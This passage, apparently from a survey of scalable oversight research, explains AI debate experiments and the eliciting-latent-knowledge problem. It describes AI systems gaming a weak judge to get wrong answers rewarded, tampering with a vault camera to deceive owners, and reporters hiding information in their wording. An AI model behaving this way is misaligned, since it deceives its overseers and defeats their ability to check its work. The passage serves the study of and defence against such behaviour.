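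The challenger first claims that the step that copies email addresses will drop some customers. The defender replies that this step reads every record. The challenger agrees, but adds that the new database allows only one customer per email address, and that the program skips any record the database rejects. The defender accepts both points but argues that they don't matter, because the company's sign-up form has always refused an address already in use. The challenger answers that in 2021 the company bought a rival and loaded the rival's customers from a file, without using the form.

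The dispute has narrowed to whether any customers in the old database share an address. The manager counts 2,000,000 records but only 1,999,640 different addresses, so the move would lose 360 records, which nobody could have learned from the program's text alone.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar debate about a pull request. The debate ends with the judge looking up which version of a software library the company's live system uses.

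The manager accepted without checking that the new database rejects duplicates and that the program skips them. This was reasonable because the defender would have denied either claim if it could. But if the two systems were working together, or both misread the program, the manager would have no warning.

Now suppose the challenger argues that the company will lose customers because the new system makes everyone choose a new password. The defender predicts that 1% will leave, and the challenger predicts 15%. They can argue about what happened at other firms, but these customers have never faced this change, so the manager can't look up the answer and can only judge which forecast sounds more plausible. The company could find out more by moving 1,000 customers first. If 40 of them left, both forecasts would look wrong. The debate showed which trial to run, but the company would still have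 to run it.

### A mistake that neither side can find

A debate can also fail even when the judge could check every step. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Elizabeth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. The example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so the honest debater can't tell which and has to challenge a range at random. If it picks a range without a factor, the dishonest debater's claim about that range passes every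 check.

A judge might see through this example, since the quick test is a much simpler argument. But in experiments where people debated physics problems, obfuscated arguments also arose and were hard to tell from honest ones.

Suppose an argument that the migration is safe has 100 steps, and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 99% chance of missing the mistake. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 95 steps. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because many true conclusions need them.

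### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a method that doesn't require the honest side to find the mistake. One AI system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim down further. The two systems repeat these steps, and a human judge checks the final claim.

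Apart from a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's score in each round is

*s* × (*t* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the claim, and *t* is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. The prover sets *s* to +1 if it says *p* is too low and −1 if it says *p* is too high. In the last round, *t* comes from the human judge. In earlier rounds it comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of claims, so the prover scores by showing that the estimator has been inconsistent.

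Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, while holding that one of them must be false and that the whole argument therefore fails. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, its average score is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

Saying that 90% is too high also earns nothing on average. In an ordinary debate, an opponent who had to pick one claim to attack would miss the false one nine times out of ten.

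The researchers proved that a prover can guarantee itself a certain minimum average score in this game if it tells the truth, can answer every smaller claim and has a "stable" argument. They also proved that, for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average score to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore expect at most about 60% of the score a truthful one can guarantee, so training on these scores should favour correct answers.

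An argument is *stable* if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. That majority disappears only if at least 10 of the 40 are mistaken. If exactly 10 are mistaken, picked at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being mistaken and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. By contrast, suppose an argument has 50 steps, all essential, and exactly one, picked at random, is wrong. Each step has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 50.

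A prover with an unstable argument may lose even when its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. In the migration debate, arguing that all 50 steps of the program work would be a poor strategy for the prover. It would do better to offer several independent tests, such as a trial run on a copy and a comparison of old and new records, so that the conclusion would still have support if one test were faulty. We don't yet know how many important claims have stable arguments.

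In the proof, the estimator's computation is comparable to the prover's only when the prover makes few claims at a time, because it includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. A trained estimator might need much less computation. The proof also lets the estimator use the prover's abilities, which makes sense if both are copies of one model but not if the estimator is a weaker system. The first version of the theorem, from 2025, used an incorrect definition of stability, which three members of the team corrected in the July 2026 revision.

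### Does debate beat asking the model?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, compared with 22% of consultancies. The questions were about stories that the debaters could quote but the judges couldn't read. In later tests, much of debate's advantage disappeared when judges could see the same material as the debaters.

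Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a weaker model judge whether a strong model's program or logic puzzle solution was correct. The judge could see everything. It heard either only from the model defending its own answer or also from a critic, which was free to agree. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

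In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges, as well as AI judges, on questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played either both debaters or a single expert arguing for one answer. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate or the expert's argument.

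| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single expert | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the gain for GPT-5.2 probably isn't. Debate clearly helped people, though 58% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The debate group also had more room to improve than the group that heard a single expert. Group discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy. In panels made up of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

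The single expert was also a weak baseline, because the researchers made it argue for the false statement half the time. A good model is right much more often than that when someone simply asks it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used this harder comparison. Its 192 participants answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually right. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

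Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw the model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Some also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Those who received suggestions scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

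Overall accuracy can understate the value of an oversight method, though. Someone who always copies the model's answer scores 75% but never catches a mistake. In training, rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than withholding a reward from a right one. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues' critic helped, it cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Such a critic can be worth having even if the judge is still less accurate than the model.

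### When training rewards persuasion

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, faulty logic or length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whichever side that was. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick may do less. But training that rewards winning would also select effective tricks.

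A model can learn to mislead a weaker judge, and training it to criticise solutions as well as write them can partly prevent this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which a Gemini model was trained to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the judge read only the solutions, the Gemini model soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so the reward rose while accuracy fell. When the Gemini model was also trained to criticise solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

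This worked only because the team limited critiques to 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The limit prevented that, but it also stops a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the incentive to win that models have in ordinary debate. Two models work together to find the *crux*, the particular point behind their disagreement, and either can change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But the method assumes that both models are working toward the correct answer. If they agree on a wrong one, the judge will usually accept it, so the method offers little protection against a deceptive model.

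### Facts that nobody has measured

The researchers could score the judges in all these experiments because somebody already knew the answers. None of the experiments tested whether debate helps people predict what will happen when someone uses an output. Success on a logic puzzle is weak evidence that debate helps with such predictions, since the judge of a puzzle has everything needed to check the answer.

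Debate and decomposition help a judge reason further from things the judge can check. They can bring out a fact a debater knows and the judge can confirm, like the shared email addresses. They are less suited to knowledge a model has picked up from patterns in its training data and can't justify step by step, and Christiano doubts that debate can bring out all of it. They also can't supply a measurement nobody has made. If no one knows how customers will react to new passwords, adding debaters won't tell the company, though it may give the company a better list of things to find out.

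### What the laboratories use

OpenAI uses AI critiques to help people check outputs. If such critiques count as scalable oversight, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* goes too far in stating that there is "no documented case" of leading AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into the process by which people rate outputs for training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's automatic code reviewer as a practical check on code that its staff can't review thoroughly. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz describes this as scalable oversight in practice and reports that the reviewer runs on all of OpenAI's internal pull requests. About 80% of the reactions to it were positive, which shows that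 programmers liked its comments but doesn't measure how many faults it missed. Trębacz also warns that programmers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

The statement is more accurate for debate. Google DeepMind's debate training was a research experiment on mathematics problems, and OpenAI's reviewer writes critiques without a second system arguing the other side.

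*Comprehension Audits* proposes testing the people as well. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Under the proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of a laboratory's research, such as a change to how it trains models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design thoroughly and its results well, but wouldn't have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything.

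The audits would make it harder for staff to approve work they hadn't understood. People in a 1996 experiment checked an automated system more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision, which is some evidence for this effect. However, the team behind the customer migration could still pass such an audit without knowing about the shared email addresses.

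## Eliciting latent knowledge: when the model can foresee what its evaluator cannot

The team behind the customer migration didn't know that the move would lose 360 records. If the model that wrote the program had read the old database, it may have used the fact that some customers shared an address without mentioning it. Researchers use the term *latent knowledge* for facts that a model uses to make predictions but doesn't state in its output. *Eliciting* this knowledge means getting the model to state it truthfully.

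### When asking the model can help

Elicitation helps only when the model can foresee something the team can't. If the team also knows about the shared addresses, it can fix the program without asking the model. If neither can foresee how customers will react to new passwords, the model's most honest answer is that it doesn't know, and the company still has to try the move on 1,000 customers.

The team may not be able to tell which situation it is in. A model that lacks the fact about the addresses and a model that has it but doesn't report it may both write that they expect no problems.

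### Information that training doesn't bring out

In 2020 Paul Christiano divided what a model knows into accessible and inaccessible information. Information is *accessible* if people can check it directly, using other accessible information, or if a model trained on things people can check would give it as a by-product, which Christiano calls transfer. For example, a model trained to predict a comet's position over the next year might also predict its position 200 years from now, though nobody alive today could check that prediction. All other information is *inaccessible*.

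*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, an essay that explains the idea, lists Christiano's examples in pairs, including these:

| Accessible | Probably inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What is on my computer screen? | Is my computer compromised? |
| What does my financial statement say? | How much money do I really have? |
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

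A model that predicts what a screen will show has to account for malicious software that can change the display. It might correctly predict that an infected computer will display "No threats found". People can check that prediction by looking at the screen, but the training doesn't reward the model for adding that the message is false. A security expert might find the infection by taking the machine apart, so hidden facts like this one can be more or less accessible to people.

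### The answer the trainer will like best

Trainers could also ask the model about things they can't check, and reward answers that are plausible and consistent. Let L(*x*, *y*) be the *loss* for giving answer *y* to question *x*, where the loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Training then favours a simple policy:

Given *x*, choose the *y* with the lowest L(*x*, *y*)

In effect, this policy replaces the question "Is the computer compromised?" with "Which answer will the trainer like best?" A truthful model does as well as this policy when the trainer finds the truth plausible, and worse otherwise.

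Christiano thinks the pleasing policy may also be easier to learn. A capable model can already predict what people will find convincing, but to answer truthfully it must also learn to translate what it knows into human terms. A less capable model may do better by telling the truth because it can't predict its trainers well enough to please them, so success with small models is weak evidence about larger ones.

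The *Reply* imagines a world that has machine learning but hasn't discovered the law of gravity. People train a model to predict where the planets will be, which they can check, and to explain why the planets move as they do. Since they don't know the law, they can reward only explanations that sound right, and the model may learn to produce those.

Christiano's wider worry is competition between AI systems. Consider a system built to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example of a goal that would be disastrous for a powerful system to pursue. People can count paperclips, so a model trained to predict the count an hour ahead might also predict it 50 years ahead. But human flourishing depends on inaccessible facts, such as what people are really thinking. We might therefore be able to recognise the plan that makes the most paperclips but not the plan under which people flourish.

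Systems with countable goals could then use everything they know, while people who want to flourish could use only the part of that knowledge they can check. Christiano compares these people to a company that makes every decision by running quick experiments on things it can measure. The company would end up with unmaintainable code and lose its customers' goodwill, because its experiments don't measure maintainability or goodwill. The argument depends on long-range predictions being accessible by transfer, and Christiano is unsure whether they are.

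### A vault with a camera

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, made the problem more precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system controls many devices to protect a diamond from thieves. The owners can see the diamond only through a camera.

The system considers many sequences of actions. For each one, a model called the *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the forecast video instead. The system learns to predict their judgements and carries out the sequence whose video it expects them to rate highest.

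The action, the predicted observation and the reality are three different things:

| Action | What the camera will show | What will happen | Rating from the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap the robber | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond is safe | Good |
| Do nothing | Empty pedestal | Robber takes the diamond | Bad |
| Play the camera a recording | Diamond on its pedestal | Robber takes the diamond | Good |

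In the earlier notation, the action is the output *y*, and the predictor estimates P(*o* | *w*, do(*y*)), the chance of each camera recording *o*. The owners care about P(*w*′ | *w*, do(*y*)), which includes where the diamond will be. Trapping the robber and playing a recording get the same rating, and the more sequences the system considers, the more likely it is to find a trick like the recording.

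The owners could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. A good enough planner might get past every camera, and the owners would have to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The predictor has to account for the recording to predict that the camera will still show the diamond after a theft. The owners could therefore attach a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" Unlike the shoppers who rated a chatbot before their television arrived, the owners wouldn't have to wait for the result.

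### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that both people and the predictor reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and a probability for each possible result. Once the known variables are filled in, a standard calculation gives the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance of a theft, and that a theft would leave a diamond on camera only once in 1,000 times. If the video shows a diamond, the chance that someone stole it is

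(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 9,000. The predictor's net may also include the camera's wiring. If the predictor works out that the camera is playing a recording, the picture will look the same with or without a theft, so the chance of a theft is still 10%. Other variables, such as an open door behind the pedestal, might then raise it to nearly 100%.

The *direct translator* is a reporter that works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, whereas a person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the matching value.

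The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It calculates what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the owners train the reporter on 1,000 easy clips from a vault run by a weak AI system. The diamond stays put in 900 of them. In the other 100, a robber takes it in plain view or tampers with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice. The owners label every clip correctly.

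| Clips | Direct translator: correct | Human simulator: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy clips used in training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 later clips with tampering that people can't detect | 10 | 0 |

If the loss is the share of wrong answers, it is zero for both reporters in training, so the labels don't favour either one. The owners can't fix this by adding the ten difficult clips to the training set, because they would wrongly label them "safe". If three such clips got in by mistake, the direct translator would have a loss of 0.3% and the human simulator would still have a loss of zero. Any error in the labels therefore favours the human simulator.

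Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, though they suggest ways to reduce them. Trainers could penalise an answer only when they are confident that another is better, and could use an AI critic to point out how their judgements might be mistaken. But even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well.

### Can better data break the tie?

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A *builder* proposes a method for training the reporter, and a *breaker* describes a possible situation in which that method would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation has to be coherent, but it doesn't have to be likely. The builder then has to change the method or show that the situation is impossible.

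The builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator labels the clip correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong.

The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter answers correctly about every clip that a human operator could devise. It still fails if the AI system tampers with the camera by using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

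The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people such facts, perhaps with debate or iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if these methods work as well as anyone could hope, training a model may be a much cheaper way to discover facts than teaching people. For example, it may cost far less to train a successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, than to train a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The builder could run out of money before people understand everything the predictor uses, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed people would still miss some tampering.

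The budget matters because the researchers want honesty to add little to the cost of training. Otherwise, developers who skipped it would have an advantage.

As a last attempt, the builder could have a computer search for the changes to a person's Bayes net that would make it predict the video best. The changed net might predict very well but have no variable for "diamond", so the person couldn't say whether the diamond was safe.

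### Matching the model's concepts to ours

An *ontology* is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification* means working out which parts of a model's ontology correspond to things people care about. Christiano and colleagues use the term for the simple case where the predictor reasons with an unfamiliar Bayes net.

A person might think of the diamond as one object, while the predictor represents it as atoms. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, and the direct translator would have to recognise them as a diamond wherever they were. A model can also represent the world in less detail than a person does. For example, it might forecast politics from principles about whole societies, with no variables for what any individual believes.

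Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, where neither ontology is a more detailed version of the other. They compare the task to being given the code of a simulation that contains our whole world. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules themselves, but by watching the code run, they might work out in a few years which parts represent tables and chairs.

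The researchers could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. Real predictors might also contain learned processes that pursue their own goals, and the researchers had only a rough idea of how to handle those.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) suggests that better data alone probably won't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Training would also have to take account of how the reporter works internally. The *Reply* similarly argues that people can't establish a model's honesty from its inputs and outputs alone.

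One way to do this is to penalise complexity:

Total loss = share of wrong answers + λ × size of the reporter

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. When two reporters make the same number of mistakes, the smaller one scores better. Suppose a human simulator takes 10 million numbers to describe, because it contains a model of how people reason. A direct translator for a simple predictor might take only 1 million, because it only has to map one set of concepts to the other. Training would then favour the direct translator.

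The breaker replies with a larger predictor. If its ontology is further from ours, the dictionary might take 50 million numbers. The human simulator would still take 10 million, because the people it models haven't changed, so training would favor it.

Penalising computing time runs into a similar problem. With a predictor of 10¹³ variables, a direct translator might have to look up a huge number of them to answer one question. But the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator has to work everything out from scratch. Christiano and colleagues therefore found this idea more promising. Someone may find training questions that are slow for a human simulator and quick for a direct translator. An encrypted message wouldn't work, because the predictor can't read it either.

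The builder can also penalize the use of results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so the penalty should fall heavily on the human simulator, whose answers depend on what people will see. The breaker imagines a robber who first makes sure that the camera will show the diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. The predictor can then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the diamond will be safe. The human simulator can therefore answer first and gets the smaller penalty.

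### Checking answers against one another

People might catch a human simulator by comparing its answers. Suppose a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and two clips are nearly identical except that the edge of the picture shows in only one. The human simulator reports a theft only in that clip. A person who saw both answers would be suspicious, so training could penalise such inconsistencies.

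The breaker replies with a reporter that works out which set of answers will pass the checks. If this takes more computation than translating the truth, a penalty on computing time would favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it won't always take more, but they describe their argument as far from watertight.

### The prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals. An entry only had to survive all the counterexamples the Center had already described, not solve the problem. According to the Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. The Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

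Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. Two situations can produce the same video even though the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, while the direct translator's answers differ. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal numbers as a random seed to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers vary but give no information about whether the diamond is safe.

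Others wanted the answers to be useful to a second AI system, for instance by helping it reconstruct the predictor's internal numbers. A reporter could then hide those numbers in its wording, since ten free choices between two phrasings can encode any of 1,024 messages. If the trainers standardised the wording, the reporter could hide the numbers in its answers to questions where people don't know the truth, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

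Another entry considered a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The tenth attempt takes about 0.002 seconds and falls between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the robber did almost the same thing as before. Training could penalise such jumps, but the direct translator's answers could jump too if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

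Another group of entries proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first would be honest because its predictor was simple, and each later one would need only a small adjustment. This could fail if a predictor starts to use a completely new way of forecasting. The previous reporter's translation wouldn't cover the new method, and it might be easier to add a human simulator for that part than to extend the translation.

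The Center had already considered most of the approaches it received. This suggests that the obvious ideas don't work in the worst case, though the Center both wrote the counterexamples and judged the entries. Many of the counterexamples also assume that a human simulator can be much simpler and faster than a direct translator, which nobody had shown to be true of any real model.

### Does the predictor know where the diamond is?

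Christiano and colleagues list features that would make something a clear case of knowledge, though they don't define knowledge formally. The question should concern something concrete that affects what the camera shows. Some part of the predictor's calculation should reliably track that thing, and this tracking should improve the predictions.

A model can predict well without having the knowledge that people hope to find in it. The *Reply* presumes that a model that forecasts the planets well has in some sense discovered Newton's laws. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that people in ancient times could predict the positions of the stars without Newton's laws.

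The same objection applies to the vault. Once the camera is playing a recording, the picture no longer depends on where the diamond is. If the theft will never show up on video, training on video doesn't reward the predictor for tracking the diamond. Asking the predictor where the diamond has gone might then be like asking the company's model about customers' reactions to new passwords.

But the predictor does need to account for the recording itself. Christiano and colleagues point out that the owners could reject the plan if they learned only that the video wouldn't show what was happening in the room, without knowing how the trick worked or who had the diamond. This answers the objection well when the danger is a misleading video, but it helps less with a side effect that never influences anything the model has learned to predict.

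### Is the worst case the right test?

A counterexample shows that a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Christiano and colleagues concede that elicitation may be easy in practice. A reporter trained on easy questions might answer hard ones truthfully too, and researchers can test this in the laboratory. Developers might also manage with weaker AI systems that people can supervise, and use those to find a better method.

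They focus on the worst case because a method that works for systems at human level might fail, with little warning, soon after systems pass that level. Working on paper also lets them consider many methods in the time it would take to build and test one. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

This is the right standard for anyone who wants a guarantee. It is much less useful to a developer choosing between imperfect methods this year, who needs to know how often each one fails on models in use. A reporter that misses 5% of tampering would fail this standard, but it could still prevent many diamond thefts.

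### From tomorrow's facts to long-term plans

Christiano and colleagues ask only for *narrow elicitation*, which means truthful answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Suppose someone secretly replaces a chair at 7:05 with another that looks the same. If the owner asks at 7:06 why the chair hasn't changed, answering that nothing has happened to it would plainly be wrong. The reporter doesn't have to explain concepts the owner has never heard of. If the new chair came about through physics unknown to humans, the reporter could answer that the cause is beyond the owner's understanding.

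Such modest answers might not help anyone judge a plan that takes decades. The researchers suggest a chain of trust, which starts with the owner using the reporter to compare possible versions of themselves 24 hours from now. A version who has missed a meal, for example, looks worse than one who has eaten. The owner picks the version they would most trust to make the next choice. The AI system predicts whom that person would pick for the following day, and so on for a very long time. It then takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best. Nobody alive today has to understand the distant future, because wiser people later in the chain will.

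Small risks could add up over time. If each day's choice has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already run it in ordinary life, where our choices today affect who we will be tomorrow.

Manipulation is a harder problem. A ten-second advertisement might be so well designed that, five years later, the person who watched it devotes their life to making paperclips, even though no single day in those five years looks wrong. The researchers tentatively suggest considering other advertisements that the person might just as happily have watched. If almost all of those lead to a person who doesn't care about paperclips, the AI system should give little weight to the one who does. This comparison would require the system to answer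 questions about events that never happened, and the researchers aren't sure that narrow elicitation could provide those answers.

Narrow elicitation would be very valuable even without the chain, because people could reject any plan that the model predicted would soon harm or deceive them. With a pension reform, for example, they could learn whether pensioners would be able to afford food next winter. To learn whether the reform was good in the long run, they would have to trust a long series of predictions about what future people will think, and no one has shown that an AI system can make such predictions.

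### Asking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center soon changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. In ordinary clips, the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but now it does so because the robber made a careful copy.

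A detector would find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, for why the diamond appears in clips without tampering. For each new clip, it would check whether the same explanation still holds, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. Nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, so the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator wouldn't arise. But a new camera might also change the explanation and raise an alarm, so the owners would have to work out which alarms mattered.

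The method needs a precise definition of "explanation", which researchers still lack, and a way to find explanations for large models. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls the search for explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk. In 2024, the Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

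### Estimating how often a model would fail

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan has since moved further from asking questions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a method for calculating, from a model's weights, how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to lower that figure. Ordinary tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

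Researchers at the Center have an algorithm that works out how a simple network's outputs behave by following probabilities from layer to layer. For networks with random weights, it is more efficient on average than running the network on random inputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, the team moved to such networks after studying language models. The method is still far from working on a trained model with trillions of weights.

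Latent knowledge still matters in this plan. A finished model may store facts in a form that nobody can extract, so the Center wants to record new structure as training adds it. If a model learned that a certain refrigerant destroys the ozone layer, the estimate of its behaviour would take that fact into account, even if no human had discovered it. Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan, and the researcher who wrote the overview admits they cannot explain how it would work.

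Christiano returned to the Center in 2026 as its executive director. According to *Returning to ARC*, the plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

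Christiano sees the work as a backup in case other methods fail. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano thinks that if the Center's plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

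## Experiments on getting models to report what they know

While the Alignment Research Center works on theory, other researchers have tested elicitation methods on existing models. They build or find a model that has a piece of knowledge but doesn't state it, apply a method, and count how often the method reveals it. This requires them to know the answer themselves, which limits what their results can show.

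### Questioning a model and reading its activations

Some methods only question the model. A tester can reword a question, ask it many times, or write the first few words of the answer and let the model continue.

Other methods read the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. The most common tool is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on statements they know to be true or false. If a model had only two activations, and the probe's weights for them were 2 and −1, a statement that produced activations of 1.5 and 1 would have a total of 2, which the usual formula turns into an 88% chance of being true. Activations of 0.2 and 1.4 would give −1, or 27%. Real probes combine thousands of activations. A probe is about the simplest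 form of the reporter in the SmartVault, which would also read a model's internal calculations.

### A probe trained without answers

If people supply the labels, a probe may learn their mistakes. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to 1. Training tries to reduce

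(*p*_yes + *p*_no − 1)² + (the smaller of *p*_yes and *p*_no)²

The second term rules out a probe that always gives 50%. The researchers hoped that few things in a model's activations besides truth would fit this pattern.

Unfortunately, many other things fit it too. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that a probe can score perfectly by tracking something irrelevant. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana". A probe that gives "yes" 100% and "no" 0% when the word is there, and the reverse when it isn't, makes both terms zero. When the researchers added random words like this to real questions, the method often found a probe that tracked the words instead of the truth.

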